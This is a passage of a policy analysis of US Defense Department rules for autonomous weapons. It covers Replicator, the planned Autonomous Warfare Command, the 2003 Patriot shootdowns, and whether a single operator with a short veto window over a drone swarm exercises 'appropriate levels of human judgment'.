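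Replicator's leaders knew the directive well and were unlikely to overlook it. Admiral Christopher Grady, then the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ran the initiative with Hicks, and any autonomous weapon in it that wasn't exempt would have needed his approval. Horowitz directed the office that receives requests for review and, according to Hicks and Sherman, was especially influential in judging whether the goal was technically feasible. Hicks herself could waive the review in an emergency. But these officials were working to a two-year deadline that they had helped set, and a reviewer in that position may find it harder to refuse approval. There is no public evidence that this affected a decision about any weapon.

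Hicks and Sherman complain that many officials can each block a Pentagon program, but none can approve one alone. The senior review has the same structure. Their objection is reasonable for purchases such as trucks, but for a weapon that picks its own targets, three separate chances to refuse seem worth some delay.

### What became of Replicator

By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems, according to current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). The Washington Times (2025) also reported that the program seemed to have fielded only hundreds and that the exact number was classified. Hicks and Sherman cite a former official who said thousands more were on contract when he left in June 2025, but say they do not know whether the Pentagon met the goal in time. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator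 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) might help show how useful the first systems were, but the office classified the whole report and offers no redacted version.

Responsible Statecraft, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, wrote that the Pentagon had struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. Some of the drones were unreliable, and some had been little more than concepts when officials selected them. An attack swarm with a veto window depends on this kind of software to assign the drones, announce the targets and relay the operator's veto before the drones strike. Replicator is therefore poor evidence that the United States has already fielded such a swarm, though it suggests that the Pentagon wants to be able to.

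In 2025, the Pentagon moved Replicator to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) reported that senior officials said in December the work was continuing, with wargames and a focus on larger, longer-range attack drones. DAWG had $225.9 million in the fiscal 2026 budget. By May 2026, the plans had become much larger, as shown by the title of a Defense One opinion article, *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026).

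### Current drone programs and the planned command

Most of the drones the Pentagon ordered in early 2026 were much simpler than swarming drones. At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), Travis Metz described Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion program. The program had just tested drones from 25 companies at Fort Benning and was about to order 30,000 small one-way attack drones, with three more rounds to follow. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said the program focused on first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers through a video feed.

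The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, so many of these drones may fall outside it. Software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a vehicle the pilot has picked would make them semi-autonomous. They would need the senior review only if someone modified them to choose their own targets for attack. Nearly the same hardware could fall under three different sets of rules within a year or two, depending on its software.

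Metz said that troops scored the competing drones on ease of use and lethality. These are sensible measures, but they are not the criteria for the fielding review. A drone can score well on both without giving anyone a realistic chance to stop a mistaken attack. None of the three Pentagon officials mentioned the directive in an opening statement at the hearing.

The hearing took place days after the United States used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, against Iran. Wicker identified them as the LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. Senator Jack Reed said American forces had deployed hundreds of one-way attack drones. "One-way" only means the drone destroys itself when it strikes. If planners give it the coordinates of a particular building before launch, it is semi-autonomous, no matter how far it flies without a pilot.

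DAWG is responsible for the larger drones and small attack boats. Its director, Major General Steven Marks, told the senators that its engineers work alongside operators to solve problems in real time. This could help a developer discover early that a veto window is too short, but it could also lead to frequent software changes, any of which might take a weapon outside its approval.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since moved twice to reorganize this work. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that around the start of July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that on September 30 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army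 or Navy has to organize and equip its own forces.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a November 30 memo that set the command's timetable. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and have a first working version of the command by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization in law, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

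The 2023 directive gives the commander of the new Autonomous Warfare Command no role in submitting weapons for senior review. Like other combatant commanders, that commander would be responsible for using weapons only as approved. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command whose leader submits weapons for the review, presumably because it buys much of its own equipment. The Pentagon created DAWG within Special Operations Command, so that command's leader could submit DAWG's weapons. A swarm bought by Autonomous Warfare Command would still need approval, so the Pentagon would have to add the new commander to the list of officials who submit weapons or have one of the armed services submit the swarm.

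### The public record of reviews

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." That agrees with what Kendall, the former acquisition chief, told Scharre. The Congressional Research Service also reported in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, as Human Rights Watch later recounted.

After the 2023 directive took effect, officials gave different answers about whether any weapons were under senior review. That summer, Horowitz told DefenseScoop that there were always many conversations about different systems but that he couldn't comment on any particular one. In August, a senior Pentagon expert said, "We have started that process," and added that it was "not unclassified". In September, a spokesperson declined to comment on weapons that had gone through the review or were in it. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’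 gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), published that November, reports that another spokesperson would not tell the Associated Press whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

Reviews may have begun in 2023, but officials' shift from answering "none" to not answering does not prove it. The expert's remark about having started gives the idea some support, though the expert may have meant only that the department had begun to apply the new procedures. If officials refuse to comment whatever the true answer is, outsiders can learn nothing from the refusal. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of March 2026, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or had already developed them.

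In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress required an annual report to its defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that each report must cover weapons that were approved, refused or granted waivers, as well as those still under review. The reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the requirement ends on December 31, 2029, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. A later amendment, also in ETO AGORA, requires the reports to cover legal reviews too.

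The annual reporting requirement dates from the end of 2024, so the Pentagon should have submitted at least one report by December 2026. It is not clear from public sources whether the committees have received any. Even an unclassified report may not be published, and the Pentagon could put the names of the weapons in the classified annex.

Even a complete list of reviews would omit decisions to exempt weapons from review, which may be the most important decisions for veto windows. If officials accepted a manufacturer's argument that an operator selects a target by staying silent, the swarm would count as semi-autonomous and go through ordinary purchasing, without the three officials approving or refusing it. The swarm would also avoid their review if officials accepted that an attack drone was "defending" the other drones in its swarm. Officials don't have to publish their reasons for exempting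 a weapon, so if the list were empty, outsiders couldn't tell whether nobody had built such a swarm or officials had read the definitions generously.

Outsiders also can't judge how demanding the review is, because they don't know whether the officials have ever refused a weapon, how many mistaken attacks operators had to stop in a trial, or how long a veto window the officials would accept.

Hicks and Sherman defend their secrecy about Replicator by saying that China and Russia try hard to steal information about new American weapons. In 2024 the Pentagon issued a guide to what had to stay classified about the initiative. The argument for secrecy is strong for a drone's range, its software and the plans for using it. It is also strong for the veto window, because an enemy who knew its length would know exactly how long to jam the link. The argument is much weaker for a yearly count of weapons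 reviewed, approved and refused, which the Pentagon disclosed in 2019, when it was zero.

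## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the power to stop an attack in time

Under the 2023 directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. The Department of Defense does not define unacceptable damage or set a minimum time for stopping an attack. The US Army found out how hard it can be to stop an attack in time when its Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

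*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot holds fire until an operator authorizes the shot, which makes it an approval scheme. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile already in flight. Only a shot in automatic mode tests a veto directly, so it matters which mode each battery was in.

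### The Tornado: one minute and a wrong label

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, the Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They launched, as the rules on self-defense allowed, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

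The crew could not tell from the screen that errors lay behind that symbol. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, which made them so broad that a landing jet could meet them. The British board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

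The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery lacked its own links to headquarters. The published summary does not give the firing mode. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which Scharre wrote in 2016 for CNAS, a Washington research institute, puts the battery in a semi-autonomous mode that required human approval for each engagement, and the operator approved this one. The British account also describes a crew that decided to fire and then launched. Some doubt remains because Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but he does not say which mode this battery was in. The Tornado shootdown was therefore probably a failure of human approval rather than of a veto.

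The case still matters for a swarm with a 20-second veto window, because the Patriot crew had three times as long and only one target to consider, and they got it wrong. The board found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hesitating would have given the mistake time to come to light because the missile needed the crew's approval to launch. The swarm's operator would lack this advantage, since an attack subject only to a veto goes ahead if the operator hesitates.

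The board made twelve recommendations, five of which are listed in the public summary. One was for research into IFF failures on the Tornado, and another for closer coordination between planners and operators over the use of airspace. The other three were about sharing the board's report, learning from it and following up on what the Americans did after their own investigation. The air commander who reviewed the findings added an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. None of these published recommendations were for specific changes to Patriot, which belonged to the US Army.

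### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, American commanders apparently wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. Hawley explains that units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On April 2, near Karbala in central Iraq, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries under that headquarters were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The engagement came a few seconds after the order, according to CNA (2018), a military research organization. The Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over Baghdad.

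On this account, the F/A-18 shootdown is a direct test of a veto, because the system needed no further input to fire once the launchers were ready. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An operator could make the same mistake with a swarm that can switch between waiting for approval and attacking unless vetoed.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different, official version. According to a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. If the center did so knowingly, the F/A-18 shootdown was another bad human decision, not a missed veto. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Hawley calls the order to make the launchers ready "tantamount to an order to engage", and Central Command may have described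 that order's effect instead of its wording. Hawley's version is probably the better guide, since it is more detailed and CNA also describes an automatic engagement.

The sources also disagree about what the operators were looking at. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track, and the Patriot missile, with no ballistic missile to hit, locked onto the jet with its own seeker. CNA and Central Command say the system or crew misidentified the jet itself as a missile. In that case, a careful check might have saved White, because an early-warning aircraft had already reported his plane as friendly. CNA faults the operator for not examining the track information before giving the order. But if Hawley is right, the track did not show an aircraft that the operators could have recognized, and they would have had to work out that the missile did not exist.

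According to Central Command, two batteries and the command center all reported the same missile, which made each of them "increasingly confident". A swarm could give its operator false confidence in the same way. If three drones run the same software, their agreement on a label is weak confirmation, because all three may misidentify the same tractor.

The operators had one more chance to stop the attack after the launch. An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, since it thought there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action. The director had the power to abort, so the dispute was over whether someone in that position could have been expected to use it in the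 seconds available. Anyone judging whether a human veto over a swarm works faces the same question.

### How far crews trust the machine

Patriot did well at the job it was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With about 60 batteries monitoring that traffic, even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. The board thought the system's "largely automatic" operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles.

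It also reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended fixing the IFF, sharing more information between air defense systems, and giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Air Force acted faster. After the second shootdown, Hawley recalls, it barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Waiting for permission often left too little time to stop a ballistic missile, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war.

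The crews' deference was therefore partly a result of instruction. An internal Army investigation, which CNAS quotes, criticized the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case of automation bias that comes from an organization's policies and procedures. It also concludes from aviation that interface design can contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. If that is right, choosing more skeptical people to operate a swarm would not be enough to prevent it.

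Two shootdowns can't show how often operators defer to a machine that is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell counted such errors in a drone experiment, but with only twelve participants. Hawley's observations of later Patriot crews suggest that this tendency is hard to remove. The Army began teaching trainees that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, but did not substantially lengthen their training. In later tests of software upgrades, crews still made the same sort of mistakes, particularly when events did not go as expected. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

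Operators can also misjudge a target when the system's data is correct. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft would. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces part of the problem to the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to work this out by comparing readings taken at different times. An engineer at the manufacturer had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s but was overruled, partly because screen space was limited. Design choices like this heavily affect how long an operator needs to judge a target.

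### Forty drones and one operator

In the F/A-18 case, the operators faced one supposed missile. An attack swarm may report targets faster than anyone can examine them. In a hypothetical example, a swarm of 40 drones reports a new vehicle every 5 seconds. A single operator has 20 seconds from each report to veto the attack, and she needs 8 seconds to judge each picture. She reviews the pictures in the order they appear.

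| Target | Announced at | Judgment ends at | Window closes at | Judged in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 8 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 24 | 30 | Yes |
| 4 | 15 | 32 | 35 | Yes |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 40 | Only just |
| 6 | 25 | 48 | 45 | No |
| 7 | 30 | 56 | 50 | No |

She has 12 seconds to spare on the first target and 3 seconds less on each one after that. She finishes judging the fifth just as its window closes, so any delay in pressing the button or sending the signal would make that veto late. The drone attacks the sixth vehicle at 45 seconds, while she is still looking at its picture.

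If she works strictly in order, she never catches up, and every judgment after the fifth comes too late. She can do better by skipping targets she has no time to finish. But she can judge only seven and a half pictures a minute while the swarm announces twelve targets, so in the long run she can judge at most five in every eight. Even if each of the 40 drones announces only one target, she can judge at most 26 in time, and at least 14 drones attack vehicles she has not properly checked.

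Reaching 26 also requires a display that clearly shows her which timers still leave her 8 seconds, and she may have to give up on a picture she has already started to examine. She must work for about three and a half minutes without a pause and take exactly 8 seconds on every judgment, though a vehicle half hidden by a barn might take 15.

A longer window helps with a short burst of targets but not with a steady stream. With 60 seconds instead of 20, she could judge the first 18 targets before falling behind. If the swarm announced only 40 targets, she would need a 125-second window to judge them all. That delay may be practical against parked vehicles, but a moving vehicle could travel a long way in two minutes, and the drone would have to follow it. If the announcements continued indefinitely, no fixed window would be long enough, because she would still judge only five of every eight targets.

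### Whether an overloaded operator is still supervising

The definition of a supervised weapon concerns damage and doesn't require an operator to examine every target, so the manufacturer could reasonably argue that the swarm qualifies. If the software mislabels one vehicle in twenty, 14 unexamined attacks would include fewer than one mistake on average. The manufacturer could add that the Pentagon exempts supervised weapons that defend against saturation attacks, when too many missiles arrive for a crew to check each one. If supervision meant checking each target, no weapon could count as supervised during such an attack.

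The argument about saturation attacks is strong, and it rules out the strictest reading of the definition, but it depends on what else the weapon might hit. When dozens of missiles are flying at a base, nearly everything the weapon engages is likely to be hostile, and waiting is dangerous. The swarm is searching 25 square kilometers of countryside that may contain farm traffic, and the vehicles it finds may not be threatening anyone at that moment. Patriot's record in 2003 shows this difference, because the same automation that dealt with nine Iraqi missiles was dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

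An average error rate also isn't enough, because operators must be able to intervene when the weapon fails. The 2023 directive lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. A fair example of faulty interaction is an operator who falls behind because the drones report targets too quickly.

The operator could stop a repeated error more easily than an isolated one. If the software started labeling every tractor as an armored vehicle, she could notice this in the first two pictures, by 16 seconds, and cancel the whole attack before the first drone strikes at 20 seconds, provided she has a button that stops all the drones at once. A single ambulance, sixth in a list of otherwise genuine targets, would be in much more danger. The earlier pictures would not suggest a problem, and she would reach the ambulance too late unless she skipped ahead.

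Patriot's operators had a similarly mixed record. They did not prevent either shootdown, but CNAS credits them with regaining control quickly and preventing many more friendly losses. That is a real advantage over a weapon that nobody could stop. But commanders had ten days between the two shootdowns to change how the batteries worked, though the change failed. With the swarm, they would have less than four minutes between the first announcement and the last of the 40 drones' strikes.

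The better reading is that the swarm fails the definition if its operator could not stop a foreseeable mistake that would kill people who were not meant to be targets. The definition depends on what the weapon is "designed to provide", and a designer who knows how often the swarm announces attacks and has measured how long an operator takes to judge each one also knows whether the operator can keep up. The law of war tolerates a degree of collateral damage, so "unacceptable" could be read to allow some wrongful deaths. But that tolerance applies to harm that a commander has weighed against the value of a target, and it is harder to extend to an ambulance that the software mistook for a target.

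The attack swarm needs the senior review even if it meets the definition, so failing to meet it matters more for escort drones that a manufacturer describes as supervised and defensive. Those drones would lose their exemption from the review if their operator fell behind in the same way.

### Slower announcements, group vetoes and earlier limits

The simplest remedy is to announce targets more slowly. If the swarm announced one every 8 seconds, the operator in the example would never fall behind, and the fortieth announcement would come less than two minutes later than before. One every 12 seconds would give the operator extra time for difficult pictures, and all 40 announcements would still take under eight minutes. That delay matters little on a ninety-minute mission, unless the vehicles are about to escape or are firing on friendly troops. A second operator would also solve the problem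 if the two divided the announcements, but a commander who chose a veto in order to use fewer operators may not want to supply one.

Group vetoes would let the operator cancel several attacks at once. If the swarm finds eight vehicles on one farm track, it could show them together and let her stop all eight attacks with a single press. She could also cancel every attack north of a river. The directive's narrow definition of a specific target group would not prevent this, because it limits what an operator can select for attack, not what she can call off. Group vetoes are good for stopping attacks that are obviously wrong, but they do little to help her find a single mistake. Eight vehicles take longer to examine than one, so if she gives the group the same 8 seconds, she could easily miss an ambulance among seven trucks, and the attack on it would go ahead.

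CNA argues more broadly for moving human judgment to an earlier stage. It found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from US forces in Afghanistan, where people decided when to fire. In 2011, soldiers expecting an attack mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one and wounding four. Since 2009, commanders there had put more effort into planning, for example by studying normal civilian activity in an area before an operation. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA attributes this partly to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under pressure. These were changes to how people fought a counterinsurgency, so they are only indirect evidence about drones that choose their own targets.

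For the swarm, a commander could use the same approach to exclude a village from the search area, or send the drones out at an hour when nobody is farming. The commander could also cap the number of attacks that go ahead without an answer from the operator, so that after two, for instance, the drones would have to wait until she responded. The directive already requires a weapon to stop or get more input if it can't keep an engagement within its intended constraints, so a cap would fit its rules. It would also limit the harm if the operator were overwhelmed or had collapsed.

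Some of these measures have to be in the design from the start. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American technology policy group ARI, argues that once a system is in service, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". ARI wants developers to submit their design choices for review before the government awards a contract. Ding draws a similar lesson from Patriot, whose developers put off getting most feedback from soldiers until the software was nearly complete, when basic changes were difficult. If testers discover only at that stage that operators need 15 seconds to make a judgment instead of 8, the Pentagon may find it easier to blame the operators than to rebuild the swarm.

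Limits set before an attack can also be wrong. People with plenty of time to think had written the criteria by which the Patriot battery classified a landing Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered every such missile in the world, but the British board thought a much narrower description would have been enough for that war. A commander who launches a swarm under default settings could repeat that mistake and leave an operator 20 seconds to notice it.

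## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires of a veto

The 2023 directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it does not define the phrase. A swarm whose operator can't keep up with the targets it announces could meet the standard if it is enough for a commander to make the judgment before launch, using a map and an intelligence report, but it probably fails if somebody has to be able to judge each attack.

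### How officials have explained the phrase

The requirement first appeared in paragraph 4.a of *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The 2023 revision kept it but changed "shall be designed" to "will be designed". Human Rights Watch pointed out that "shall" indicates an obligation, while "will" suggests only that something is certain to happen. A Pentagon official replied that the department's style guide rules out "shall", so the change probably means nothing.

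Commentators immediately disagreed about the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, complained that it "leaves a lot open to interpretation", especially while people were still arguing over whether humans are worse than machines at deciding when to shoot. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, welcomed the looseness because one directive had to cover every kind of military system. It paraphrased the standard as human "control", a word that American diplomats later deliberately avoided.

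Most of the explanation of this standard came from US diplomats at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. According to Just Security, a US statement in 2016 described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the talks, called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Computers might perform some of those functions better than people. In the American view, the main issue was whether machines help carry out what commanders and operators intend.

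The working paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon, but she exercises little or no judgment if she reflexively approves whatever strikes it recommends. Conversely, a machine can carry out a judgment that a person has already made. An operator who reflexively lets the timer run out during a veto window exercises no more judgment than one who reflexively approves, but the swarm might still be carrying out its commander's judgment.

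The Congressional Research Service takes the standard to mean that people make broad decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, not that they control it manually. That reading does not bind the Pentagon. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) is better evidence of the government's own view. It lists, as one use of autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets "that the commander or operator did not know of" when activating the weapon. A swarm searching 25 square kilometers for armored vehicles does this. The government evidently doesn't think a weapon fails the standard merely because nobody knew the individual targets at launch.

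The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its main legal guide for commanders and military lawyers, takes a similar position. It says the law of war imposes duties on people, not weapons, and so does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. But a person who uses a weapon with more sophisticated autonomy may have to take greater precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or having it deactivate itself after a certain time. Having an operator watch a swarm, ready to veto its attacks, is one way to monitor it, and the Manual may require a commander to take that precaution in some circumstances but not in others.

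None of this specifies for a developer how much judgment is enough. Before the 2023 revision, FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported Horowitz's view that the directive had established a strong commitment to human judgment. Yet he and Scharre had warned in 2015 that terms of this kind become empty platitudes without clear definitions. Saxon's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), quotes that warning and argues that the phrase has no basis in international law, and that debating its wording distracts from which decisions people must keep.

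### Judgment at launch or judgment of each attack

On what might be called the commander reading, a person exercises the required judgment mainly before launch. The brigade commander decides that enemy armor is in the search area, that destroying it justifies the risk to any civilians nearby, and that the software is reliable enough for that terrain. She also estimates how long her information will stay accurate and limits the mission to ninety minutes accordingly. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whom Saxon quotes, similarly argue that humans are never really "out of the loop", because they choose when and where to deploy a weapon and what limits to program into it.

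Under the attack-by-attack reading, the directive requires human judgment about each target. The strict version requires a person to judge every target before the weapon strikes. A swarm with a veto window can't satisfy this, because it can strike a target that nobody has judged. The looser version requires only that a person be able to judge each target, with enough information and time to stop a bad attack, and a good veto could satisfy it.

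The strict version, in which a person must judge every target, can't be a general rule of the directive, because officials may approve weapons that attack without further intervention. The looser version is also hard to defend as a general rule, because officials may approve autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. The directive's wording also suggests that neither version is a general rule, since it requires only that a weapon's design "allow" people to exercise judgment.

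The commander reading doesn't fit the whole text either. If a commander's decision were always enough, there would be little reason to mention operators. Under the 2023 directive, weapons need clear interfaces so that operators can "make informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". At the first senior review, officials must also look at human judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", and employment comes after planning.

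*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* treats limiting this requirement to envisioned uses as a step backward. Developers now have to show only that people can exercise judgment in the uses the developers envision, and troops may later use the weapon in other ways. This worry is reasonable, although a big enough change of use would require a new review.

The most sensible way to combine these passages is to ask what the commander could settle before launch. If she settled everything that matters, the operator may need only to watch for surprises. If she left something open, such as whether to hit a gun parked beside an occupied farmhouse, a person still has to decide it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed turning this kind of thinking into explicit if-then rules. Each rule would name the kind of human control the law requires, given the mission, the place and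 the way the weapon performs its task. The directive contains no such rules, but its "appropriate" standard leaves reviewers free to write them.

### The case that the swarm meets the standard

Suppose scouts have watched the search area for a week. The civilians left when the fighting came close, and an enemy tank company has moved in. The commander has seen the swarm's test results from similar terrain. She forbids attacks within 300 meters of the one village and limits the mission to ninety minutes. With the same information, she could lawfully order artillery fire on a wood where tanks were hiding, and nobody could recall the shells. Few people would say she had failed to exercise judgment. The swarm leaves more room for human judgment than artillery does, because an operator sees at least some of the vehicles and can stop those attacks.

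Saxon, who opposes handing such decisions to machines, concedes part of this. He notes that soldiers often fire at targets many kilometers away and pilots bomb from high altitudes, and he thinks calling all such attacks unlawful is untenable. He also accepts that an autonomous weapon, which has no fear for its survival, can hold its fire while doubts about a target are resolved. The United States (2019) similarly told the UN talks that autonomy could reduce the risk of civilian casualties.

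A careful decision to launch a swarm could also meet Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 criteria for human control over weapons, without anyone approving individual attacks. In Saxon's account, the criteria require people to make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, with sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. They also require tested weapons and properly trained operators. Saxon finds the criteria circular, since "sufficient" information means enough to make an informed decision. He has a point, but the criteria still exclude some launches, such as one ordered by a commander who doesn't know how often the software mistakes tractors for guns.

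A commander needs to know more to approve a swarm attack than to approve artillery fire, which weakens the comparison between them. A shell lands roughly where she aims it, so she can find out what is there first. With the swarm, she approves a large area and the software chooses where to strike within it. To make an equally good judgment, she has to know what the drones could find anywhere in 25 square kilometers at any time in the next ninety minutes. She might know this in an evacuated battle zone, but she almost certainly doesn't in working farmland.

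The lawyer William Boothby, whom Saxon quotes, thinks mission planners can sometimes establish in advance that programmed attacks will comply with the law in all foreseeable circumstances. Saxon answers that war is too unpredictable for this, and that planning only brings the weapon "to the entrance of the battlespace". His answer is convincing for a weapon that patrols for days, but less so for one that spends ninety minutes over empty country, where civilians could still arrive, such as a family returning for its livestock.

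The case for the swarm also assumes that the veto is an extra safeguard on an already sound plan. That depends on whether the commander would launch the same mission with the veto disconnected. If she would, the operator's overload matters much less. Otherwise, she is relying on the operator to catch mistakes, and her judgment is limited by how likely the operator is to catch them.

In the earlier example of 40 announcements, the operator had no time to examine 14 of them. If the software mislabels one vehicle in twenty, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack among those 14 is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. At one in a thousand, it is about 1.4 percent. The consequences matter as much as the odds, and they depend on the location. A mistaken attack in the evacuated zone will most likely hit a wreck or an abandoned truck, but one in farmland may hit a tractor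 with someone driving it.

### The case that it does not

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranks the ways people can supervise weapons. He adapted the ranking from engineering research on automation, and its fourth level describes a veto window.

| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
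|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the program provides | Could be acceptable, with time to deliberate |
| 3 | Approves a target that the program selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a restricted time to veto the program's target | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt, invents causes and intentions, and ignores missing information. It can lead an observer to mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or to see a man as hostile when he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it. Sharkey argues that a short time to veto leaves "no room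 for doubt or deliberation". An operator who has 8 seconds to check a picture already labeled "self-propelled gun" is likely to accept the label.

He also objects that an attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which undermines the law's presumptions in favor of civilians. This is a stronger argument against a veto window than the psychological one, because it applies even when the operator thinks clearly. Since July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. With a veto window, if the operator is still unsure when the timer runs out, the drone attacks even if she believes she should not attack.

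A defender could reply that the software's label is itself information that the vehicle is a military objective. That is a fair reply if tests have shown the label to be reliable in similar terrain, but a poor one when the operator has seen something the software may have missed, such as a red cross on the roof. A second button that pauses the timer would help by letting the operator act on a doubt without having to decide in a few seconds that the target is wrong.

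The government's own 2018 working paper also supports the critics. It says that an operator who reflexively approves strikes exercises little or no judgment. By that standard, an operator who never reached the sixth picture exercised none over that attack, so the judgment would have to come from the commander. But if the commander launched the swarm over farmland expecting someone to check each target, nobody judged whether that vehicle was a lawful one.

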